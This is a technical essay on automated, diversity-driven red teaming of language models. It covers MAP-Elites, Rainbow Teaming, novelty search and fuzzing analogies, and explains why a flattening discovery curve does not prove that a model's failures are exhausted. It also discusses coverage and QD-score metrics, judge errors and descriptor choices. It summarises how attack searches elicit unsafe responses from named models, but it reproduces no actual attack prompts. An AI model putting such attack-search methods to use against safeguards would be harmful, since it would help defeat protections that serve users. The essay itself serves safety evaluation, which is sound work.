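# Knowing when a diversity-driven search for model failures has run out of new failures

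## How a diversity-driven search works and why it stops finding failures

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. Evaluators, called the red team, look for inputs that make the system do what its developers meant to prevent. If the system is a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, they might look for wordings that get it to help with a crime it would normally refuse to discuss. People are slow at this, and Mitra (2026) points out in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* that they converge on similar attacks. So researchers also use software to write attacks, often with the help of another language model.

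Such a test has three parts. The target model is the model being tested. The attacker is the program or model that generates the test inputs, together with its starting examples and its rules for altering them. The judge is the model, classifier or person that decides whether a response counts as a failure.

Shihab and Afrin (2026) observe in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* that an attacker that maximises only its success rate tends to return many variants of one strategy. A diversity-driven search rewards the attacker for finding different failures and stores them in an archive sorted by kind. Eventually the archive stops growing. Sometimes this is because the model has few failures left to find, but the attacker, the sorting scheme or the judge may also have reached its limit while many failures remain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that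 risks are not necessarily low because a red team did not identify them, since bugs often escape detection, particularly when the team has limited access or resources.

### The MAP-Elites loop

Many diversity-driven searches for model failures descend from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* with engineering design in mind. In their running example, an ordinary optimiser returns the single fastest robot it can find, while MAP-Elites returns the fastest robot for each combination of height and weight, such as tall and light.

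The user first chooses the features that matter, here height and weight. These are the behaviour descriptors. Cutting each one into intervals gives a grid, and each compartment of the grid is a cell. The archive holds the best solution found so far for each cell, its "elite". The search then runs as follows:

1. Generate some random solutions, measure the performance and features of each, and put each one in the cell where its features place it. If two land in the same cell, keep the better.
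2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make an altered copy of its occupant (a mutation), or combine two occupants.
3. Measure the performance and features of the result.
4. If the cell it belongs to is empty, or holds something worse, store it there. Otherwise throw it away.
5. Return to step 2 until some stopping criterion applies.

The user chooses the stopping criterion. Mouret and Clune suggest a time limit, a computing budget or a property of the archive, such as a certain percentage of filled cells. They also caution that some cells may never fill, either because no solution can exist there (physics may rule out a robot of a certain height and weight, for example) or because the search fails to find one that does exist. The user can't tell which reason applies just from seeing that a cell is empty.

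### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this loop to language models. Each solution is a prompt, and its performance is how unsafe the target model's response is. The main safety experiments used ten risk categories, such as criminal planning or self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play, which gives a grid of 100 cells.

Each iteration starts with a random prompt from the archive. The program then chooses a destination cell, favouring cells whose current entries are weak. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, once to fit the destination's risk category and once to fit its attack style. The program drops the result if it is too similar to the original prompt, which happens to about 24% of rewrites. Otherwise, it sends the new prompt to the target model. A second language model, the judge, compares the target's response with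 the response to the cell's current prompt, and the program stores whichever prompt produced the more unsafe response in the cell.

Two of these choices affect how to interpret a stalled search. In the original MAP-Elites, the program measures where a new solution belongs after making it. Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell beforehand, which avoids relying on a possibly inaccurate classifier, but then no step in the loop confirms that the rewritten prompt has the style its cell requires. The judge also compares pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time. Samvelyan and colleagues explain that an attacker can reach the top of any fixed numerical scale, after which the program cannot recognise a better prompt and the archive hardly updates. A search that uses a fixed scale can therefore stall even when there are better prompts left to find.

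After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the 100 archived prompts succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, as judged by GPT-4. These were small open models from 2023 and 2024. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) reports that the method also helped Meta evaluate and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models.

In a follow-up experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the prompts from twelve archives, then tried 300 prompts from three archives that they had held back. The success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. They then ran the whole search again, which let it adapt to the retrained model, and 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded. The held-back prompts alone would have made the model look almost free of this sort of failure.

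They acknowledge two limits of the method. People choose the features and categories in advance, and the grid's size caps the number of prompts the archive can hold. Once all 100 cells are full, entries can improve but the archive cannot grow, so the count of filled cells stays at 100 whatever the target model is like.

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) dropped the rule of one prompt per cell and scored candidates in parallel. As a result, it kept about 10,418 distinct prompts against one target model, compared with 100 for the older method. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trains several specialised attacker models instead of only rewriting prompts. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) replaces the named categories with two continuous scales, scored by a language model and divided into a 25 × 25 grid of 625 cells.

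### Novelty search

A search for diversity does not need a grid. In novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, set out in full, the program ignores performance altogether and rewards a candidate only for behaving unlike what came before. The score of a candidate *x* is its mean distance to its *k* nearest neighbours:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

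Here μ<sub>i</sub> is the *i*-th nearest behaviour among those in the archive and the current population, and dist is the user's chosen measure of difference. A high score means the candidate is in a region the search has rarely visited. If the score passes a set threshold, the candidate enters the archive, and similar candidates score lower from then on.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in two mazes, treating each robot's final position as its behaviour. In the easier maze, novelty search needed 18,274 attempts on average to produce a robot that reached the goal. A search that rewarded closeness to the goal needed 56,334, because dead ends near the goal trapped it.

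A robot can be programmed in endless ways but can end up in far fewer places, so a search can run out of new behaviours long before it runs out of new programs. What counts as a new behaviour depends on the distance measure. If the measure compares only where robots end up, two robots stuck in the same corner are identical, however differently they got there. Lehman and Stanley stress that the measure has to capture the differences one cares about. A novelty archive stops growing when every new candidate is within a threshold distance of an old one, and lowering that threshold would make the archive grow again even if the system under test hadn't changed.

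### Fuzzing

Software engineers have studied the stopping question for longer. Fuzzing means feeding a program many automatically generated inputs, in the simplest case random ones, and watching for crashes and other faults. Engineers measure how much of the program the inputs have exercised by counting coverage elements, which are units of code that a test can execute, such as a branch or a basic block (a run of instructions with no jumps in the middle). A blackbox fuzzer gets no feedback from inside the program, so it keeps generating inputs in the same way regardless of what earlier ones did.

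A greybox fuzzer gets feedback from small markers in the compiled program that record which branches each input takes. It keeps any input that reaches new code and mutates it to make further inputs. This is very nearly MAP-Elites. Huntsman (2023), in *Greybox fuzzing time-intensive programs*, lists the steps they share (select a promising stored input, explore its neighbourhood, map the results to cells, update the best entry in each) and writes that the fuzzing loop anticipated recent work on quality-diversity algorithms, the family that includes MAP-Elites. Marculescu and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for test data with feature diversity*, generated software tests with MAP-Elites itself and with novelty search, and both gave more diverse tests than a conventional evolutionary search.

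Fuzzing uses the same loop, so we can expect its lessons to carry over. But a program's branches exist before anyone tests it, and a crash is usually easy to detect, whereas testing a language model requires someone to invent the cells and a judge to read the responses.

### Five ways for the curve to go flat

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct kinds of failure found against the number of attempts. It normally rises fast and then bends, because common kinds turn up early and rare ones take longer to find. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* illustrates this with a simplified version of wartime codebreaking, in which each message uses one of 17,576 three-letter keys and some keys are much likelier than others. After 2,000 messages, the codebreakers have seen 1,009 different keys, 802 of them only once. The curve is still almost a straight line at that point, but it must eventually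 level off because the number of keys is finite.

A search has reached saturation when it has almost stopped finding new kinds of failure. Exhaustion means that no further kinds exist within the stated scope. Anyone can observe saturation by looking at the curve, whereas exhaustion is a claim about the target model, and it takes more than a flat curve to support it. At least five situations produce one:

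1. No failures remain.
2. The remaining failures are too rare for the budget. Suppose each attempt has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of triggering some kind of failure. A run of 2,000 attempts, as in Rainbow Teaming, will then miss it about 82% of the time. A million attempts of the same sort would hit it roughly a hundred times.
3. The attacker cannot produce them. Its reach, meaning everything it could generate with unlimited attempts, leaves them out, an effect that the software-testing researchers Alex Groce and John Regehr have described in fuzzers.
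4. They fall into occupied cells. The search may even trigger a failure of a new kind, but if the descriptors give it the same address as an older entry, the count does not move.
5. The judge misses them. The target model fails, and the judge records a safe response.

Only the first of these is exhaustion. A bigger budget helps the search find rare failures, but it doesn't help with failures the attacker can't produce, a grid that is too coarse, or a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

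Shihab and Afrin study process reward models, which score the individual steps of a piece of reasoning. They sort attacks into a 5 × 5 grid by type and size of edit. The best attack found in a cell gives only a lower bound on how bad attacks in that cell can get. Two edits in the same cell may differ greatly in meaning, and whole families of attack may lie outside the grid. They also built an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities and let MAP-Elites explore it, treating every visited cell as repaired. When the search had covered 96% of the cells, the worst remaining cell still had 62% of the original maximum severity.

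In a real run, the causes are mixed together. Mitra's search combined six attack strategies, six ways of encoding the text and six bands of prompt length, for a total of 216 cells. It ran against four models, with up to 30 generations of 30 prompts each. The share of filled cells levelled off near generation 20, with 36 cells filled. Mitra interprets this as convergence within the budget and attributes it to the small search space, which has only 36 combinations of strategy and encoding.

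That reading is reasonable for the grid, but it is little guide to how many failures remain. The fill curve flattened at about the same point for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, although the judge recorded no compliance from Claude and some attacks worked on the other two. The 180 empty cells probably reflect the attacker more than the models. It builds every prompt from templates around one placeholder request, so it can't vary the length much. The number of filled cells equals the number of strategy–encoding pairs, as it would if each pair produced prompts of a single length, but Mitra gives no breakdown that would show whether this happened.

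The judge may also explain why the search stopped finding failures. It looked for refusal phrases, and when Mitra checked 50 responses by hand, it had misclassified about 12% of them. Most of the errors were missed failures, and none was a refusal counted as compliance. Mitra also suspects that a larger budget might have had more success against Claude, and does not claim that the model would withstand a larger attack. The rarity of failures, the search's limited reach and the judge's errors all remain possible explanations, and the curve cannot distinguish between them.

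Munshi and colleagues offer stronger evidence because they compared several methods, giving each 15,000 queries per target model. Against GPT-OSS-20B, their MAP-Elites search filled 36% of the 625 cells. They took the empty regions as a sign that its mutations have trouble reaching parts of the space. One of their comparisons supports this interpretation. PAIR, an attack method in which a language model keeps refining its prompts, filled 63% of the same grid, including at least 168 cells that MAP-Elites left empty. Whether MAP-Elites would have filled those cells with more time is unknown.

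Of the results here, the one for GPT-5-Mini comes closest to showing that no failures remain. The search filled 72% of the cells, and no entry scored above 0.5, the threshold for a failure. Random prompting, PAIR and a tree-search method also found nothing above it, and agreement between such different methods is strong evidence. However, the highest score was exactly 0.50 for every method, including random prompting. This could happen if the model refuses everything in the same way, or if the judges give all its refusals a middling score and rarely score anything higher. Reading a sample of the responses would help to decide between these explanations.

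Even a sound claim of exhaustion holds only for one version of the model, one scope and one level of access. Retraining changes the answer, as the second Rainbow Teaming run showed, and so can a new system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text), even if the weights stay the same. When Samvelyan and colleagues gave Llama 2-chat 7B a safety-minded system prompt, the attack success rate dropped from 92% to 51%. Archives also don't carry over reliably between models. Prompts evolved against Mistral 7B succeeded 1% of the time on Llama 2-chat 7B, while prompts evolved against Llama 2-chat 7B succeeded 64% of the time on Mistral 7B. Munshi and colleagues tested only single-turn text prompts, so their results don't cover long conversations or tool use. They could only query GPT-5-Mini, so they report no result on it for the one attack in their comparison that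 needs a model's internals.

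## Measuring how full an archive is

Researchers have used many different measures for the vertical axis of a discovery curve. Some count cells, some add up the judge's scores, and others ignore the grid and compare the wording of the prompts. One measure can level off while another is still rising, so the choice of measure affects when a search appears to be finished.

### Counting cells

Let *B* be the set of all cells in the grid, *A* the set of cells that hold an entry, and *q(c)* the judge's score for the entry in cell *c*, from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). Cell coverage is the share of cells that hold an entry:

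$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|A|}{|B|}$$

The scores play no part in this. A cell whose prompt met with a refusal counts as much as a cell whose prompt got the target model to help with a crime. To count failures, evaluators choose a threshold τ and count only the cells whose entry exceeds it:

$$F_\tau = |\{c \in A : q(c) > \tau\}|$$

This measure comes closest to the number of kinds of failure found, if each cell counts as one kind. It doesn't show how serious each failure is or how many different failures share a cell. It can also change a lot with the threshold, so Wang and colleagues also plot an "archive profile", the share of archived prompts that score above each possible threshold.

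The QD-score (QD stands for quality-diversity) adds up the scores of all filled cells:

$$\text{QD-score} = \sum_{c \in A} q(c)$$

The QD-score rises when the search fills a new cell or improves an old one, so it can keep rising after coverage has stopped increasing. It can also differ between archives with the same coverage. When Wang and colleagues ran several attack methods against Llama-3.1-8B, two of them each covered 58% of the grid on average, but one had a QD-score of 45.5 and the other 64.2. Because the QD-score is a sum, many mediocre entries can outweigh a smaller number of serious ones.

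### Three models on one grid

Munshi and colleagues report all three numbers, and their results are a good example of how the three can diverge. Their first descriptor is how indirectly the request is phrased, from a plain question to a metaphor or hypothetical. The second is how much authority the writer claims, from none to that of an administrator or expert. A language model places each prompt on the 625-cell grid, and two others score the response in ten categories of harm. The entry's score is the highest category score, and anything above 0.5 counts as a failure. Each MAP-Elites search started from 100 seed prompts and ran for 15,000 queries.

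| Target model | Filled cells | Coverage | Failing cells | Mean score | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 63.04% | 370 | 0.93 | 366.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 36.32% | 146 | 0.73 | 165.8 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 72.32% | 0 | 0.47 | 213.2 |

GPT-5-Mini has the highest coverage but no failing cells. (The paper's abstract gives coverage of "up to 63%", but that is the figure for Llama-3-8B and not the highest in the table.) The QD-score is misleading here too. Munshi and colleagues write that GPT-5-Mini has the lowest QD-score, as one would expect of the safest model, but their table gives GPT-OSS-20B a lower one. GPT-5-Mini's 452 entries average 0.47 and add up to more than GPT-OSS-20B's 227 entries, which average 0.73. Ranking the models by QD-score would therefore make GPT-5-Mini look more vulnerable than GPT-OSS-20B, which has 146 failing cells.

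The count of failing cells gives the most sensible ranking, but GPT-5-Mini's count of zero depends heavily on the failure threshold. Its entries average 0.47 and none exceeds 0.50, so at least 190 of its cells would count as failing if the threshold were lowered to 0.45, even with the same responses.

Coverage of the descriptor space therefore differs from coverage of failures. In another experiment, they replaced the judges with an ordinary toxicity classifier, which often misses harmful content written in a neutral or technical tone, and ran the search again. Against Llama-3-8B, coverage barely changed, from 63.04% to 62.08%, but the number of failing cells dropped from 370 to 288. Against GPT-OSS-20B, the number of failing cells dropped from 146 to 103, again with almost no change in coverage. Someone watching only the coverage curve would not have noticed that the search had become worse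 at finding failures.

An empty cell may still be possible to fill. Against GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled 395 cells (63.20% of the grid), while MAP-Elites filled only 227. But the model failed in only 73 of PAIR's cells, half as many as in MAP-Elites'. An evaluator who chose the method with better coverage would therefore have missed at least 73 failing cells. Munshi and colleagues don't report how many failing cells the two methods share, so the combined total is between 146 and 219.

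These baseline figures need some caution, because one of them can't be right. The table lists GCG, an attack that uses the target model's internals, as covering 7.20% of the grid against Llama-3-8B, which is 45 cells, but the same row lists 173 failing cells.

Coverage also varies by chance between searches of the same model. In a smaller experiment, Munshi and colleagues ran three searches of 3,000 queries against each of five other models. Coverage averaged 27.9% for Mistral Large 3, with a standard deviation of 12.8 percentage points, and 23.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.7. A ten-point gap between two searches could easily be due to chance for Mistral Large 3 but would be very surprising for Claude Haiku 4.5.

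### The denominator problem

Coverage is the number of filled cells divided by the number of cells in the grid. Measuring how complete a search is would require dividing instead by the number of cells that some prompt could fill, which nobody knows. Mouret and Clune cautioned that an empty cell doesn't show whether anything could fill it. A search that stalls at 36% coverage may have filled only about a third of the fillable cells, or all of them. Software testers have the same difficulty when a program contains code that no input can execute.

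The unknown number is smaller still for failures, since it includes only cells where the target model can be made to fail. The 146 failing cells found for GPT-OSS-20B could be nearly all that exist on that grid or a small part of them.

Pooling several searches gives a lower bound on how many cells can be filled. In the grid of Munshi and colleagues, a prompt's cell depends only on the prompt, so it stays the same whichever model is the target. The search against GPT-5-Mini filled 452 of the 625 cells. If the scoring model is consistent, at least 452 cells have a prompt that fits them, and the search against GPT-OSS-20B filled at most about half of the cells it could have. More searches can raise the lower bound but can't establish an upper bound, because the remaining cells may require combinations that no prompt can have, or the searches may not have found the right prompts yet.

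Coverage varies widely between target models, which is puzzling if the prompt alone decides the cell. Even random prompting covered 0.80% of the grid against GPT-OSS-20B, 5.28% against Llama-3-8B, and either 4.96% or 9.01% against GPT-5-Mini, for which the paper gives both figures. Some of this variation may be chance, but some may come from the "empty-cell quality threshold" of 0.05 in the list of settings. If this means that a cell counts as empty when its best response scores below 0.05, then a model that refuses flatly will have low coverage, while a model whose refusals the judges score at 0.4 will have high coverage. In that case, the search did explore some of GPT-OSS-20B's empty cells and found the model safe there, but the coverage figure doesn't separate these cells from unexplored ones.

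Comparisons between papers are even less reliable, because the grids differ too. Rainbow Teaming filled its whole grid in Samvelyan and colleagues' safety experiments. When Wang and colleagues ran it on their own grid of 14 risk categories by 11 attack styles, it covered 40% of the 154 cells against Llama-3.1-8B, 46% against Qwen2.5-7B and 66% against Gemma-2-9B. The lower coverage does not show that these models are harder to attack than the ones in the original experiments.

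The rule for placing prompts had also changed. Rainbow Teaming normally picks the cell before it writes the prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues use classifiers to assign a cell based on the finished prompt and the response, so a prompt can land in a different cell from the one the attacker aimed for. Since their risk category depends partly on the response, which cells can be reached may also change with the target model. Percentages of 154 cells and of 100 cells, filled under different rules, aren't on a common scale. Neither are QD-scores, which can't exceed 154 on one grid but could reach 625 on the grid of Munshi and colleagues. Wang and colleagues note that a different list of attack styles could change their absolute scores.

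Comparisons within one grid are much safer. With the same target models and judges, Wang and colleagues' method covered 96% to 98% of the 154 cells, which shows that an attacker could fill most of the cells Rainbow Teaming left empty. Samvelyan and colleagues found a smaller difference when they searched for trivia questions that a model answers wrongly. Their method filled 97% of the trivia grid, while a version that wrote every question from scratch filled 90% and left gaps mainly among the short questions.

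### Success rates

Attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attacks, but researchers count different things in the denominator. Samvelyan and colleagues divide by the number of prompts left in the archive at the end. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to write varied attacks and divides by the number of prompts it generates.

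An archive's success rate can be much higher than the success rate of all the attempts made during the search. Failed attempts drop out of the archive as better prompts replace them, so its success rate tends to rise as the search goes on. Rainbow Teaming's archive reached 92% after 2,000 iterations, which could happen even if only about one attempt in twenty worked.

Under either definition, a success rate doesn't measure variety, because the same attack can succeed a thousand times. When Samvelyan and colleagues ran their search without its similarity filter, the archive's success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike because the search reused effective prompts in several cells. Counting filled cells doesn't reveal this either, since near-copies with different labels fill different cells. Detecting them requires comparing the prompts themselves.

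### Measures that ignore the grid

Corpus measures quantify how varied a set of *n* prompts is. Zhao and colleagues use several, and they calculate the main ones only on successful attacks so that variety among unsuccessful attacks doesn't count.

Mean pairwise embedding distance compares meanings. A language model turns each prompt into a vector of numbers, its embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The measure averages the cosine similarity over all pairs and subtracts it from 1:

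$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

(The formula that Zhao and colleagues print divides by *n* instead of the number of pairs. On sets as large as theirs it would give large negative values, so their reported results presumably come from the version above.)

Self-BLEU compares wording. BLEU, a score originally made for machine translation, measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses all the other prompts as the references for each prompt, and averages:

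$$\text{Self-BLEU}_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{BLEU}_k(x_i, X \setminus \{x_i\})$$

Here *X* is the whole set and *k* is the length of the word sequences. A high value means the prompts repeat each other. Samvelyan and colleagues report this value, which rose from 0.42 to 0.79 when they removed their filter. Zhao and colleagues subtract it from 1, so a high "Self-BLEU" in their tables means more variety.

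Distinct-*k* is simpler:

$$\text{distinct-}k = \frac{\text{number of different } k\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } k\text{-word sequences}}$$

Both of these measures treat a reworded attack as something new, even if it makes the same request in the same way.

The Vendi score tries to estimate how many truly different prompts a set contains. It starts with a table of the similarity between every two prompts, divides each value by *n*, and takes the table's eigenvalues λ<sub>i</sub>, which add up to 1 and describe how the set splits into groups. Then

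$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The result is 1 if all the prompts are identical and *n* if they have nothing in common. The table can use any similarity measure, and Zhao and colleagues calculate one version from embeddings and one from word sequences. Most of their published scores are far below 1, the lowest value the formula allows, so they must have rescaled the scores. The published scores can still rank methods but can't be read as a number of prompts.

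A made-up example shows why none of these measures can replace a count of the kinds of attack found. Suppose a search produces 1,000 successful prompts, of which 990 are copies of one attack and the other ten are unlike it and unlike each other. A grid that separates them has 11 filled cells. The Vendi score is 1.08 and the mean pairwise distance is 0.02, close to the 1 and 0 they would be if the search had missed the ten rare attacks. Yet rare attacks are the main reason to keep a long search running. The Vendi score can also rise when the search finds nothing new. If the attacker later produces the same 11 attacks in equal numbers, the score rises to about 11.

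The measures were reasonable for testing whether Zhao and colleagues' attacker, DiveR-CT, writes more varied attacks than earlier ones with a similar success rate. Their main target was a small model based on GPT-2, and each run generated about half a million prompts. At a success rate of about 87%, DiveR-CT's mean pairwise distance was 5% higher than that of an earlier method that rewards curiosity (0.378 against 0.360), and its embedding-based Vendi score was 45% higher (0.110 against 0.076). At success rates near 69%, the earlier method was slightly ahead on distinct-3 (0.673 against 0.648), although DiveR-CT led on all four of the main measures. The evidence favours DiveR-CT overall, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on the measure.

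A search can score well on all these measures and still miss a whole category of failure. In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues used a toxic-language classifier as the judge, and DiveR-CT found no attacks related to cybersecurity. It did find such attacks when they switched to Llama Guard 2, which covers more topics. The embedding-based Vendi score was 0.110 with both judges (for the first, this is the score at DiveR-CT's highest success rate). In a grid with a row for cybersecurity, that row would have been empty with the first judge. Corpus measures can't show such a gap because they don't check the attacks against a list of expected categories.

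A flat curve of average distance can also mislead because repeating a prompt barely changes the average. The earlier method rewards each new prompt for its average distance from all previous prompts. Zhao and colleagues show that after *t* prompts, writing a near-copy of the latest one lowers this reward by at most about 2/(*t* + 1). After 10,000 prompts that is 0.0002, so the attacker can keep repeating an unusual prompt and lose almost no reward.

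DiveR-CT instead uses the average distance from the 16 nearest earlier prompts, much as novelty search does, so a repeat immediately lowers the score. When Zhao and colleagues put the average over all earlier prompts back into their method, the mean pairwise distance improved from 0.391 to 0.411, but the other three main measures got worse, one of them only slightly. The attacker had improved on the measure it was trained on without becoming more varied overall.

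*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compares several kinds of measure on the same searches. The program it describes sorts prompts into groups by similarity as it runs, without a fixed grid. Shelar and Desell ran four versions of the program ten times each, with 2,000 evaluations per run. One version typically ended with 89 groups and another with 2, but the version with 2 had the higher median score among its fifty best prompts, 0.80 against 0.69. With so few runs, the difference in scores may be chance, but having more groups clearly didn't guarantee stronger attacks, and it didn't consistently produce more varied ones.

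Among the strongest attacks, those scoring at least 0.9, one version had 21 groups that covered 20 topics. Another had 70 ungrouped prompts that covered only seven topics, and 34 of those prompts traced back to a single starting prompt. A simple count would rank the second version far ahead. Shelar and Desell recommend reporting scores, group structure, variety of meaning and topic coverage together. The number of groups also depends partly on the grouping rule. With the same similarity measure, one rule divided 3,139 prompts into 463 groups and another divided them into 10.

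## How the choice of behaviour descriptors makes or hides saturation

The designer of an archive decides how many kinds of failure it can distinguish. The same search record can therefore give a flat discovery curve on one grid and a steep one on another.

### Resolution

Suppose a search makes 500 finds, and they fall evenly at random into *m* cells. Each find misses a particular cell with probability 1 − 1/*m*, so the expected share of filled cells is

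$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^{500}$$

| Cells | Expected filled cells | Filled share | Chance that the next find fills an empty cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 99% | 0.7% |
| 625 | 344 | 55% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 488 | 5% | 95% |

The same two scales could be cut into 10, 25 or 100 intervals each. The same search could then look finished on the coarsest grid, because the number of filled cells has stopped rising, but barely begun on the finest, because almost every failure it finds still fills a new cell.

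Real finds tend to cluster in a few cells, so they fill less of the grid. If 90% of the 500 finds fell into a tenth of the 625 cells, the search would fill about 18% of the grid instead of 55%. Munshi and colleagues made 15,000 queries per model on a grid of that size, an average of 24 per cell. Spread evenly, those queries would have filled nearly every cell, but their MAP-Elites searches filled between 36% and 72%.

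A finer grid isn't always more informative, because the scores used to place prompts on it have limited precision. In the experiments of Munshi and colleagues, a language model scores each prompt from 0 to 1 on both scales, and language models often give round numbers. If the scores were all multiples of 0.05, four of the 25 intervals on each scale would stay empty, and at most 441 cells (71%) could fill. The fullest archive has 452 filled cells, so the scorer must sometimes give other values, though 452 is suspiciously close to 441. The paper also lists twelve cells in which all of five additional models failed. If its numbering starts at zero, all twelve contain a multiple of 0.05 on both scales.

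The raw scores would show whether the scorer rounds. If it does, the 72% coverage for GPT-5-Mini is close to the most that any search could achieve on that grid. On a 100 × 100 grid, a search using a scorer limited to multiples of 0.05 could fill at most about 4% of the cells.

### Four artifacts

Different failures merge when they get the same descriptor values. Munshi and colleagues' grid has no feature for the type of harm, so ten categories, from violence to fraud, share every cell. A prompt that gets the target model to help with fraud can land in the same cell as one that gets it to write malware, and the archive keeps only the one that scores higher. Once a cell's score reaches 1.0, a failure from another category that lands there changes neither the coverage nor the QD-score. If the category were a third descriptor, the grid would have 6,250 cells. The archive for Llama-3-8B, with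 one entry in each of 394 cells, would then cover about 6% of the grid instead of 63%.

Splitting has the opposite effect. One weakness fills many cells, so the curve keeps rising even though the search reveals little new about the target. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four language models each attack the same test server 100 times. The server ran three services with deliberate weaknesses, and its setup never changed. Each run lasted up to 25 steps, and the model labelled every step with a phase, such as reconnaissance or an attack on the web service. Erdem counted each distinct sequence of phases as a strategy.

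GPT-4o-mini took 98 distinct paths in its 100 runs, the local model qwen2.5-coder took 69, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite took 48. Claude Sonnet 4 took 28, but its figure isn't comparable because it ran with a different randomness setting and outages cut 39 of its runs short. An archive sorted by path would have gained a new entry almost every time GPT-4o-mini ran, while one sorted by vulnerable service would have had three cells, which a single successful run could have filled. GPT-4o-mini exploited all three services in 56 runs, and no two of those runs followed the same path.

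Some of this variety probably comes from how Erdem counted. GPT-4o-mini's runs averaged 24 steps, which gave them many chances to diverge, and the control program also told a model to move on if it repeated certain phases three times. Whether the paths should count as different depends on the purpose. Someone repairing the server has three services to fix, while someone writing rules to detect ongoing attacks may need to recognise many paths.

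Other cells stay empty because their features constrain each other. A 25 × 25 grid might plot prompt length against the number of separate instructions in the prompt. Every instruction takes some words, so a very short prompt can't contain twenty of them. If this rules out every cell on one side of the diagonal, only 325 of the 625 cells can be filled, and a perfect search would stop at 52% coverage.

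Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, describe a more extreme case, in which the descriptor is a whole camera picture. Nearly all combinations of pixel colours are impossible, so the pictures that a robot can produce fall into very few cells. The CVT-MAP-Elites variant of the algorithm can avoid this by drawing its cells around examples of possible behaviour instead of dividing the whole space evenly. The cells then depend on which examples the user had, and a behaviour unlike any of them is grouped with whatever is in the nearest cell.

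Impossible cells are hard to tell from safe ones in published results. When Munshi and colleagues compared their five additional models, at least one model failed in 193 of the 625 cells. They write that no model failed in 296 others, which leaves 136 unaccounted for. Those may be the cells that no search reached, but a table of failures alone can't show this.

The last artifact is a missing feature, which leaves no visible gap. A target model might refuse a harmful request at first and give in after ten messages, or an agent might misuse a tool because of an instruction in an email. A grid of risk categories and attack styles, such as the fixed one in Rainbow Teaming, has no separate cells for either weakness. If the attacker sends only single messages, the grid can fill completely without a test of either. If the attacker finds one by chance, the archive stores it with ordinary failures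 of the same category and style. Adding one feature with two values, single message or conversation, would turn a full grid of 100 cells into a half-full grid of 200.

### Types of descriptor

Prompt-side descriptors depend only on the prompt. Munshi and colleagues use two of them, so they can compare target models cell by cell, but two prompts with the same scores count as one kind even if the responses are completely different. Response-side descriptors depend on the target's response, so they can show that a prompt meant to produce one harm produced another. But the target then affects which cells the search can reach.

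Wang and colleagues use both types. Their program assigns the most likely risk category to every response, including safe ones, so even a refusal can fill a cell.

A fixed taxonomy divides failures into named cells, so an evaluator can see at once which are empty. It can't record a kind of failure that it has no cell for, and adding a cell lowers coverage even though the target hasn't changed. A continuous score doesn't need a list of categories, but it has no natural number of cells, so the evaluator has to choose how finely to divide it.

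People usually choose the features by hand, but a program can also learn them. AURORA, the algorithm that Grillotti and Cully developed for robots, records raw data such as camera pictures. A program called an encoder compresses each recording into a few numbers, which become the descriptors. AURORA retrains the encoder on the archive at iterations 10, 30, 60, 100 and so on, and recalculates the descriptors of every stored solution each time.

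In one of Grillotti and Cully's experiments, a robot arm pushes a puck around a table with walls. The obvious hand-made descriptor is the puck's final position, but it doesn't distinguish a direct shot from one that bounces off a wall and stops in the same place. AURORA received 50 successive positions of the puck instead. Across their experiments, they found that AURORA produced behaviours that differed in more respects than those from searches with hand-made descriptors.

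Learned descriptors make a discovery curve harder to read. Their scales change whenever the encoder changes, so the number of filled cells can jump even when the search has found nothing new. The encoder may also pick up differences that nobody cares about. To get a consistent curve, an evaluator can apply the final encoder to the log of the whole search.

People can also teach the program which differences matter. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, show an evaluator three solutions and ask which of the last two is more like the first. Training then adjusts the descriptors to reduce the loss

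$$L = \max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)\big)$$

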